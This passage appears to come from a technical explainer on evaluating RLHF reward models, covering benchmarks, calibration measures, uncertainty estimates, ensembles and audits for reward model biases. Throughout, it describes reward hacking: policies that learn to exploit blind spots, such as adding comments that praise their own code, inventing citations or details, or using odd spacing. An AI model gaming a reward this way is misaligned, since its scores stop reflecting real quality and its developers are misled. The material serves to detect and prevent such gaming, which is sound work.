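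In the main test, the reward models performed better than chance even though they received no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and general quality. Human raters scored the rejected responses 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for general helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.9 to 5.0, so the pairs do not completely isolate personal taste. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made most reward models less accurate, but first converting those questions into a list of likely criteria helped.

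The paper presents its benchmark as a faithful predictor of training results, but its evidence is weak. In a test with six reward models and a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters, the benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-N ranking and 0.37 with their PPO ranking. Two random orderings of six models would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. Two earlier personalised benchmarks did even worse.

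### Choosing a reward model from a leaderboard

Published scores for newer models are often hard to compare with the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and Lai and colleagues both leave out the Ties questions. Lai and colleagues also split each remaining question into three pairs, on which GPT-5 scored 93.4%. A model with that score could pick the right response out of four anywhere from 80% to 93% of the time, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 would beat the published table's top score of 84.1.

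Developers can also test a reward model on several benchmarks. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses six, and specialised ones continue to appear, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for research reports. But general benchmarks tend to give similar results, so using more of them adds less independent evidence than it might seem to. Across the 17 reward models in the PPO experiments, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other sets of benchmark scores. Those benchmarks also failed to predict which reward models would train the policy well.

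A high benchmark score is good evidence that a reward model can pick the best of several responses on similar tasks. For reinforcement learning, it mainly shows that the reward model is not a very poor one. It does not rule out systematic faults, since Fein and colleagues found a strong penalty for hedged answers in the Skywork model that leads the table. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model line, instead of using the published model directly. Developers can then sample responses from their own policy, label some of them, and measure both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary.

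The outcome also depends on the prompts used in training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a language model with a published Skywork reward model that had scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2. When the training used all the prompts from HH-RLHF without filtering, the language model became noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding.

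## Calibration: does the model know how sure to be?

Accuracy does not depend on the size of the gap between two responses' scores, but under the Bradley-Terry model that gap gives the probability that people will choose the higher-scoring response. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people actually choose that response, so that a prediction of 70% is right in about 70% of cases. Calibration is separate from a reward model's preference for confident wording.

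### Measuring calibration

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 held-out pairs of responses. For each pair, the developer calculates the predicted probability that people chose the higher-scoring response, then groups pairs with similar probabilities into bins.

| Pairs in the bin | Average prediction | Observed rate | Gap | Share of pairs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
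| 300 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 400 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.052 |
| **1,000** | | | | **0.073** |

The total in the last column is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (pairs in the bin / all pairs) × |observed rate − average prediction|.

On average, the predictions are 7.3 percentage points away from the observed rates. Most of the error comes from the last bin, where the reward model predicts 93% and people agree only 80% of the time.

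A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with predictions on the horizontal axis and observed rates on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. In this example, the first point is almost on the diagonal and the third is well below it. For predictions above 50%, points below the diagonal are the usual sign of overconfidence.

Another common measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if people chose the response and 0 if they didn't. If people choose a response at rate q and the model always predicts p, the average is

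q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures miscalibration, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcomes are within the group. If every prediction in the table equals its bin's average, the Brier score is 0.216, of which miscalibration contributes only 0.008. A reward model could reduce the remaining 0.208 by more reliably distinguishing clear-cut pairs from close ones.

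### Why each pair counts twice

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If a developer calculates the probability for the first response in every pair, the recorded outcome is always 1. A prediction of 70% then looks 30 points too low, even if people choose such responses 70% of the time. The reward model in the table would appear to have an ECE of 0.38.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, avoids this by counting every pair in both orders, with opposite outcomes. A prediction of 0.93 for one response is also a prediction of 0.07 for the other. In the example, the last bin gains a matching bin with an average prediction of 0.07 and an observed rate of 0.20. The gap is still 0.13, so the ECE remains 0.073.

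The reliability diagrams in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) cover only half of the probability range. The paper attributes this to its data, in which the preferred item always came second.

When we count each pair in both orders, a reward model that gives every response the same score has an ECE of zero. It predicts 50% for every pair, and the observed rate is exactly 50% because each pair contributes one win and one loss. This model is perfectly calibrated but can't train a policy, because its scores don't distinguish better responses from worse ones.

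Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model can get an ECE of zero by always predicting the average rate. The Brier score penalises this, so the model that always predicts 50% gets 0.25, worse than the 0.216 of the miscalibrated model in the table. A low ECE is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy or a Brier score.

### Rescaling the scores

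Temperature scaling corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious overall. It divides every score by a single positive number T, the temperature, before converting gaps into probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / T).

Developers choose the T that makes the observed choices in a separate set of labelled pairs most probable. A T above 1 moves every prediction toward 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away. For the reward model in the table, the best value is about 1.8.

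| Prediction before scaling | Prediction with T = 1.8 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.528 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.616 | 0.64 |
| 0.93 | 0.808 | 0.80 |

The ECE falls from 0.073 to 0.014. It doesn't reach zero because the three bins need different corrections. The first would need a T of about 1.25 and the last about 1.87.

Platt scaling adds a constant b to temperature scaling, so the probability becomes σ(a × score gap + b), where a replaces 1/T. For a reward model that scores each response separately, b should be zero if the test includes both orders of each pair, because swapping the responses must turn a 70% prediction into 30%. The constant is more useful for a judge that reads both responses together and may favour whichever comes first.

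Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages and used Platt scaling to estimate how likely it was to order a pair correctly. They fitted a and b on half of the pairs in the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench and measured an ECE of 2.8% on the other half, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Accuracy was also higher for pairs with larger score gaps. It was just under 80% on all pairs and 87% on those with a gap above 0.2, which made up about half of the total. Developers could send pairs below such a threshold to people or to a stronger model.

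### What rescaling changes in policy training

Dividing every score by the same T keeps every ranking, so accuracy and best-of-N selection don't change. In KL-penalised training, the objective becomes

average score / T − β × KL = (1/T) × (average score − βT × KL).

The factor 1/T at the front doesn't affect which policy is best, so dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T. With the temperature of 1.8 from the example, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.18. The verbal tic that appeared in 60% of responses in the earlier example would then appear in only 14%.

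A developer could get the same result by leaving the scores alone and raising β to 0.18. Developers commonly try several values of β anyway, so they may correct a global error of scale without ever measuring it. (In the original version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, T cancels out and rescaling doesn't change the advantages.)

No single β can correct a scale error that varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model's score gaps between responses are the right size for cooking questions but three times too large for medical ones, and that for each kind of question, one response should score 0.2 points above another. The table shows how much training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the better response.

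| β | Cooking question (gap 0.2) | Medical question (gap 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 403 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

With β at 0.1, the policy changes far too much on medical questions. Raising β to 0.3 fixes this, but then the policy learns too little on cooking questions. The developer would need a separate correction for each type of prompt, and enough labelled pairs to estimate each one.

Even perfect calibration on pairs wouldn't make scores comparable across prompts. Peng and colleagues tested comparability separately, using 948 single responses that users had reacted to positively or negatively. Their reward model, trained on ratings of individual responses, separated the two groups better than several models trained on pairs. It probably had an advantage, because its training data and the test labels came from the same kind of user reaction.

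### What recent measurements used as the truth

A calibration test requires observed outcomes, which aren't always human choices. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where most prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Each response's probability of being the best is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 76%, 10%, 10% and 4%.

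The researchers pooled the four probabilities from every prompt, sorted them into ten bins and compared each bin's average with the share of responses that were correct. They left out the Ties questions, which have several right answers. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings did not match exactly. The link was strongest for the questions about safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two areas, whereas a small slip can make a maths answer wrong.

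Some of the link between calibration and accuracy may be arithmetic. Suppose two reward models always give their top response a 95% chance of being correct. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points for the first and 25 for the second, even though neither model's confidence changes with the difficulty of the question.

The benchmark's answer key also differs from human preference. If labellers prefer a correct response to one with a subtle factual error only 70% of the time, a reward model calibrated to their choices should predict 70% for the correct response. It would look underconfident when measured against the answer key, which always counts the correct response as best. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of miscalibration on policy training to future work.

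*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a large improvement by a different standard. Its reward model is a language model that reads a response and assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that one response is better than another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. Suppose response A has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, while response B is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4. A always wins with a 7 and wins half the time with a 5, so its probability of winning is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Each response's final score is its average rating, 6.2 for A and 5.0 for B.

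Another training method uses responses labelled bad, normal or good, and teaches the model to concentrate its probability on ratings of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 respectively. The researchers then measured calibration on the original RewardBench, using these three quality levels instead of the nine ratings. They used labels verified by GPT-4o and people as the ground truth.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE |
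|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, before reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on preference pairs | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained with quality labels too | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The fall in ECE from 26.7% to 5.2% is relative to an ordinary language model, so it doesn't show an improvement over a Bradley-Terry reward model. The last training method also taught the model to predict the same three levels that the test measured. An ECE of 5.2% means its quality levels were fairly reliable, but a developer would have to test separately whether its score gaps predict people's choices.

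### Calibrating model judges

Language models that compare two responses can give a probability instead of a verdict. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two such judges with reinforcement learning. A judge that predicted a probability p that the labeller had preferred the second response received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y was 1 if the labeller had preferred it and 0 otherwise. This reward is one minus the Brier score for a single prediction.

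The average reward is highest when the judge predicts the true probability that a labeller will prefer a given response. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer the second response. Predicting 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for predicting 50% and 0.70 for predicting 100%. The judge can therefore learn the right probability from many prompts that each have only one label.

The table compares four ways of getting probabilities from Gemma-2-9B. Agreement is how often the judge chose the same response as the majority of the labels.

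| Method | Agreement | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the judge for a probability | 77.7% | 0.118 | 0.162 |
| Use its token probabilities for "A" and "B" | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Apply temperature scaling to those probabilities | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Train with the Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

As expected, temperature scaling improved calibration without changing agreement. It gave a slightly lower ECE than training did, but the trained judge had a much better Brier score because it separated the pairs more accurately. For the other judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, training was better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.102 compared with 0.153 for temperature scaling.

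The labels in this experiment came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which voted on each test pair ten times under different randomly chosen personas. The share of votes served as the true preference. The judges therefore learned to predict Gemini's simulated disagreement, which may differ from disagreement among people.

### Uncertainty about the score itself

A reward model may predict 50% because people are evenly split, as they often are about matters of taste, or because it was trained on too little similar data to predict which response they would prefer. More labels would resolve the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. An ordinary reward model gives one score per response and can't distinguish between the two kinds.

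Some reward models estimate a margin of uncertainty, u, around each score r. The confidence bounds are r − k × u and r + k × u, where a larger k gives wider bounds. Suppose response A scores 2.0, with bounds of 1.5 and 2.5, and response B scores 1.0, with bounds of 0.2 and 1.8. The gap between them could be anywhere from −0.3 to 2.3. The predicted probability that A is preferred is 73%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 91%.

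*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating u:

- **An ensemble of small heads.** The researchers train 20 small scoring networks on the output of one frozen language model. The score is their average, and u is their standard deviation.
- **An ensemble of adapters.** Eight sets of added weights change the language model's internal processing as well, which allows the members to differ more but costs more to train.
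- **Dropout.** The researchers randomly switch off parts of a DPO-trained model's final internal representation 20 times, and measure how much the implied reward varies.
- **A Laplace approximation.** The researchers train one linear scoring layer, then use a bell curve to approximate the range of weights that would fit the data almost as well.

In the simplified Laplace approximation that *RewardUQ* uses, uncertainty depends on how the responses in the training pairs differed. Suppose a reward model is trained on 99 pairs of responses that differ by one unit in accuracy and not at all in humour. With a standard starting assumption about the weights, the uncertainty is 1/√(99 + 1), or 0.1, for one unit of accuracy and 1/√(0 + 1), or 1.0, for one unit of humour. The uncertainty is ten times larger for humour because the training pairs contained no differences in it.

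Two reward models in an ensemble can rank every pair of responses the same way and still appear to disagree widely if one scores every response 5 points higher. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a small penalty during training that keeps each model's scores centred near zero, a step it says developers often overlook.

### Confident and wrong

Confidence bounds are useful only if they are narrow enough to separate some responses. Bounds that always ran from 0% to 100% would never be wrong, but they wouldn't show which response is better. *RewardUQ* therefore calls a prediction confident if the two responses' score ranges don't overlap, and records how often confident predictions are right and wrong. The table gives invented results for 1,000 pairs.

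| | Ranges don't overlap (confident) | Ranges overlap (unsure) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong order | 40 | 160 |

This reward model is 80% accurate and its confident-and-wrong rate is 4%. These 40 pairs are the most harmful kind of mistake for a developer who trusts the bounds, because nothing marks them for checking. *RewardUQ* combines the results into one ranking score, which rises with the number of confident correct predictions and falls with the number of confident mistakes. For the table, the score is

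400 / (800 + 0.2 × 200) − 40 / (200 + 0.2 × 800) = 0.37.

If 120 of the 200 mistakes were confident, the score would fall to 0.14, although accuracy would be the same.

The researchers trained each type of model on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on the original RewardBench. They started from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion. They tried the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters to limit compute.

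No method won everywhere. The Laplace approximation did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The size of the model and its starting point mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork reward model helped most when the language model stayed frozen, since the new scoring layers then depended entirely on what it had already learned. (That starting point also brought the benefit of some 26 million earlier preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate a better starting point from more data.)

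Larger models had higher ranking scores, but with diminishing returns. Their confident mistakes did not fall as fast as their confident correct predictions rose, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Most methods had an ECE below 0.10, so calibration alone gave little basis for choosing between them. The study did not train any policies, so it does not show whether a better ranking score leads to less reward hacking.

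### Why an ensemble can share a blind spot

Developers can train a policy on an ensemble's average score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from that score so that the policy avoids responses the members disagree on. Both methods work best if the members make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if every member's errors are unbiased and independent, training on the average approaches the best possible result as the ensemble grows. It also warns that members fine-tuned from the same language model may develop correlated errors, which averaging can't remove.

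Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much correlation matters. If J reward models have errors with variance s² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

s² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The table shows the result for s² = 1.

| Reward models | Variance with independent errors | Variance with a correlation of 0.6 | Equivalent number of independent models |
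|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

100 reward models with a correlation of 0.6 provide less evidence than two independent ones. Correlation limited the evidence from raters who share working conditions in the same way.

Best-of-N can exploit the error that remains. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on how much, on average, the ensemble overrates the response it selects. The limit is √(2v log N), excluding any error that applies equally to every response to the prompt. If the errors follow a bell curve, v is the variance of the models' average error. For the best of 1,000 responses, the limit is 1.7 points for five reward models with independent errors and 3.1 points for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

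Measuring disagreement among reward models doesn't reveal errors they all share. Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and an answer with invented citations 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9. The models agree equally on both answers, so a penalty for disagreement would do nothing to stop the policy from inventing citations. The second answer could be one point better, or all three models could be overrating it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a manual check of the citations.

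A stronger judge can provide such evidence, but its mistakes can look like the ensemble's. If the judge underrates an answer by half a point, every member of the ensemble will appear to overrate it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose comparing the ensemble with two judges whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate language model. An error that appears in both comparisons is more likely to be the ensemble's.

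In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but that all their members missed some of the same flaws. According to Afrin and Shihab, members that already differed before reward training worked better together than members that differed only during it. This fits the evidence that reward models inherit biases from their starting models. Members trained on the same pairs can also learn the same shortcuts, even with different random seeds.

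*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) later found a similar failure with language models as evaluators. The paper trained a policy on rewards from several models that assessed the policy's solutions. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved at first. With longer training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had happened with one evaluator.

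Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can also be a poor guide to which pairs need human labels. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing pairs on which the ensemble disagreed worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

### When good calibration is misleading

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated to biased labels. LMArena voters often choose an unsafe answer over a proper refusal. A reward model that predicted exactly how often they did so would have an ECE of zero on their votes, but a policy trained with it would still learn to comply with dangerous requests. Temperature scaling can't help, because the predicted probabilities would already match the votes.

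Averages can also hide calibration errors in particular groups. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two equally common weather patterns. If it rains on 20% of days in one and 40% in the other, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated when pooled. Similarly, a reward model with 80% confidence on both cooking and medical questions could be right 95% of the time on cooking and 65% on medicine. With equal numbers of each, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero.

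Calculating ECE separately for each group would expose this, but small groups give noisy results. Because ECE counts gaps in either direction, chance differences add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of 100 pairs with predictions near 50%, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of about 4 points by chance. A developer who splits 1,000 pairs into ten topics and then into bins could easily mistake this noise for miscalibration.

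Calibration can also worsen as the policy trains, even if the reward model stays the same. The earlier reward model scores responses with invented citations one point too high. If all responses are equally good, it predicts that such a response will be preferred to one without invented citations 73% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. When 1% of the policy's responses contain invented citations, this affects few pairs and the ECE is about 0.005. When 60% do, 48% of pairs contain exactly one such response and the ECE rises to 0.11. A temperature fitted before training would not have corrected this, so developers need to repeat the test with newly labelled responses from the current policy.

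Park and colleagues found a related problem with process reward models, which score partial solutions. Such a score can be read as the chance that a language model will reach the right answer from there. That chance depends on which language model is used, but that isn't part of the reward model's input. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker language models and for harder problems unlike the training data. Temperature scaling didn't correct them enough, so the researchers retrained the reward model's final layer to predict a range of likely success rates for a given language model.

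Calibration errors matter when developers use the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five attempts give more than a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If the true chance is only 10%, five attempts give a 41% chance, and reaching 95% would take 29 attempts.

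## Searching for blind spots before training the policy

A reward model can do well on accuracy and calibration tests and still have blind spots, kinds of response it consistently scores wrongly. Policy training tends to expose them, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Developers can look for them earlier by writing or altering responses and checking how the score changes.

### Three kinds of edge-case test

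| Kind of test | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| A change that should not matter | Reword "Dolphin and shark" as "Shark and dolphin" | The score hardly moves |
| A change with a known direction | Alter the year the Berlin Wall fell from 1989 to 1991 | The score falls |
| A rare prompt whose right response is unusual | Ask about a software update that never happened | "I can't confirm that" beats a confident account of the update |

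The developer knows the correct result in advance, so these tests need few human labels. The size of the score change matters as well as its direction. If the false date lowers a response's score by only 0.05 points, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 reduces the false version's probability relative to the true version's by a factor of only 1.6.

Rare prompts are the hardest to write because most of the training data favors a different kind of reply. Detailed answers usually win comparisons, so the data contains few cases in which the best reply is to admit ignorance. The opposite case is a harmless request that looks suspicious, where a helpful answer should beat a refusal.

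### Small rewrites that change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to pairs from the original RewardBench and rescored them with ten leading reward models from late 2024. Adding quotation marks around an answer might justifiably lower its score, so most of the tests made the same change to both responses and checked only whether the better one still scored higher.

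| Change | Accuracy lost, lowest to highest of the models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 1 to 2 |
| One word deleted from the prompt and each response | −1 to 4 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | about 8 to 16 |
| Formats of the two final maths answers swapped | −1 to 23 |
| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of wrong code | 35 to 86 |

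The maths result exposed a flaw in the benchmark. Every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the accuracy of an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%, so some of its original score had depended on the format.

The code comments don't affect what a program does, yet eight of the ten models fell below 50% accuracy. The same Skywork model went from 93% to 22%. Adding "# bad" to both programs left its accuracy unchanged, so the difference between the comments caused the reversal. A policy trained on these scores could get a higher reward by adding comments that praise its code than by fixing the code.

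The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that dropped what made the better response better. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand.

Adding extra spaces to both responses can't change their meaning, but this test can miss a bias toward odd spacing. If a reward model gave a one-point bonus to any response with odd spacing, both scores would rise by a point and the accuracy would stay the same. To find such a bonus, a developer has to change only one of the responses.

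### An automatic search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, changed one response at a time and had language models suggest what to change. They searched the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that leads the published RewardBench 2 comparison. For any feature A that one can describe in words, they defined two quantities:

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A),

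J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge chooses the version with A, counting ties as half.

A feature is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge does not. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a proxy for human judges.

The researchers searched separately within 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, because a reward model may favour a feature for only some kinds of prompt. In an initial check, the Skywork model favoured bold text across a broad mixture of prompts but favoured lists only when users asked for how-to guides. For each topic, the search worked as follows:

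1. Six language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered prompts that another language model had written. The reward model scored the answers.
2. A language model looked at the scored answers to each prompt and suggested features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers didn't mention that they were looking for reward model biases, so that it would not just list well-known ones. They merged similar suggestions, which left 64.
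3. Another language model rewrote answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. Comparing the versions gave estimates of R and J.
4. The search kept the 16 features with the best combinations of high R and low J, and a language model proposed four variations of each. Steps 3 and 4 repeated until the search had tried about 320 features, and the best ten went forward.

The researchers then measured the remaining features on new prompts, with rewrites from three language models made by different companies. They kept a feature only if both R and J were statistically significant after a correction for the number of features. They also removed duplicates and features that didn't seem undesirable to them. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

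The final test used prompts that no earlier step had used, and an effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. To check this, the researchers took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it, and multiplied by 17, the number of candidates. (A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if none existed.) With p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.3, for example, the result is 0.0068, below their limit of 0.01. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of them, with the range across the three rewriters.

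| Topic of the prompts | Added feature | Average change in score | Judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8% to 18% |
| The chatbot's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11% to 12% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17% to 26% |
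| Help with unethical acts | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21% to 57% |

One of the rejected candidates was ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", which raised the score by about 0.9 points. It is not a bias by this definition, because the judge chose the version with the phrase exactly half of the time. Even so, a policy that used the phrase in 1% of its answers would use it in 99% after training to the optimum with β = 0.1. Verbal tics like OpenAI's goblins can also be harmless in a single answer, so a developer who wants to catch them should also look for features that raise the score a lot without affecting the judge's choice.

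### Triple spaces and invented details

The search found the spacing bias by accident. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the first list of suggestions included spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40 points on average. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the score by 0.91 and led the search to triple spaces.

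In the final test on political questions, triple spaces added about 1.2 points to the reward score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size predicts that people would prefer the triple-spaced version 77% of the time, but the judge chose it 2% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then measured the effect in all 20 topics, with 240 pairs in each. It ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and it was positive in 13 topics. The average over the topics was only +0.07, so an audit that pooled all the prompts would probably have missed the effect.

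The other case began with the unsourced quotations. When a user asked whether an update to the game *Elden Ring* had secretly let PlayStation and PC owners play together, the original answer said only that it couldn't verify this. The rewrite added an invented statement from the game's developer. The researchers suspected a more general preference for specific, subtly false details about a made-up event, and wrote their own description of it. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time.

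Whether a policy would learn these habits depends partly on whether it produces them during training. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 1.2 points is enough to raise a habit from six in a million responses to half of all responses, but a training run might never sample triple spaces if they were that rare. Invented details are a more realistic danger, because language models already produce them.

### Testing explanations in both directions

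A developer may also want to know why a reward model scored a particular response above another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to suggest which feature of the responses was the reason, then tested each suggestion with two edits. If the reason is correct, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score.

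For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the suggested reason the better response scored higher was that it answered the question directly before giving context. Two edits supported this explanation. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and moving the direct answer to the end of the better response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

Most suggested reasons did not pass both tests. The researchers then trained explainers with DPO, using suggestions that had passed both tests as the preferred examples and failed ones as the rejected examples. On new pairs, the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the explainer and the reward model, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's unfiltered suggestions. A plausible explanation of a reward model's score is therefore more likely to fail these tests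 than to pass them, even when it comes from a model trained for the task.

To look for biases, He and colleagues generated reasons for 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. They kept those that the rewrites supported and grouped them into six suspicious patterns:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- using more polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details back
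- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

Their example of the last pattern adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy". This can be good or bad, depending on whether the confidence figure has any basis.

This design needs no list of features in advance, but 50 pairs is a small sample. A feature that affects 1% of pairs has a 61% chance of appearing in none of the 50. The researchers also used a language model to help decide which patterns were unrelated to quality, and did not measure how often people or a judge preferred each version. The six patterns are therefore only suspected biases.

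### Provoking biases in image reward models

Image generators also have reward models, which score how attractive a picture is or how well it matches a prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited several of these models for racial and gender bias.

Researchers used reward models to score matched sets of images that showed people of different races and genders in otherwise similar pictures. They used regression to estimate how much of the score depended on race, gender and their combination. They also ranked the images within each set to detect consistent preferences even when the score gaps were small. Two reward models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked images of White people highest on average. This held even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest", so the models were not simply associating White people with good qualities. For prompts that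 named an occupation, score differences between images of men and women tended to follow the shares of men and women in US jobs.

The researchers also tested the effect of optimising images for a higher reward. Without changing the image generator's weights, they adjusted in small steps the random noise it starts from. They began with pictures of people of a known race and used a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor". After optimisation with HPS, a classifier labelled 89% of the people who were not originally classified as White as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward. When the researchers lowered the reward instead, most of these people kept their original classification. Optimising with another reward model, PickScore, increased the share of images flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

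Optimising the noise is a useful step between scoring fixed examples and training a policy because it can show whether a small gap in scores is enough to change the output. A rough equivalent for language models is best-of-N, where a developer can look for features that are more common in the selected responses than in the rest.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model favours answers that open by praising the question. The developer makes counterfactual pairs and counts how often the version with praise scores higher. If praise had no effect, this would happen in about half of the pairs. The number of pairs needed to detect a true rate of p is about

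n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For a true rate of 55%, the formula gives about 780 pairs. Each pair should come from a different prompt, because several rewrites of one answer provide less independent evidence.

A developer who tests 20 features that have no effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of features, but testing each feature then requires more pairs.

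| True win rate | Pairs for one feature | Pairs per feature, testing 20 | Pairs per feature, testing 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,300 | 13,400 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,490 | 2,130 |
| 60% | 190 | 370 | 530 |
| 70% | 47 | 90 | 130 |

Testing 20 features for a 55% win rate would take almost 30,000 pairs. A plan in stages is cheaper:

1. List the 20 features and write down which version people should prefer. Use prompts from the planned policy training and answers from the current policy.
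2. Screen each feature on 200 pairs, and keep the five that look most suspicious.
3. Test those five on about 1,170 new pairs each, with the false-alarm limit at 1% (5% divided by five).
4. Have people compare a sample of the same pairs without seeing the scores. A feature is a problem if the reward model favours it more often, or more strongly, than people do.

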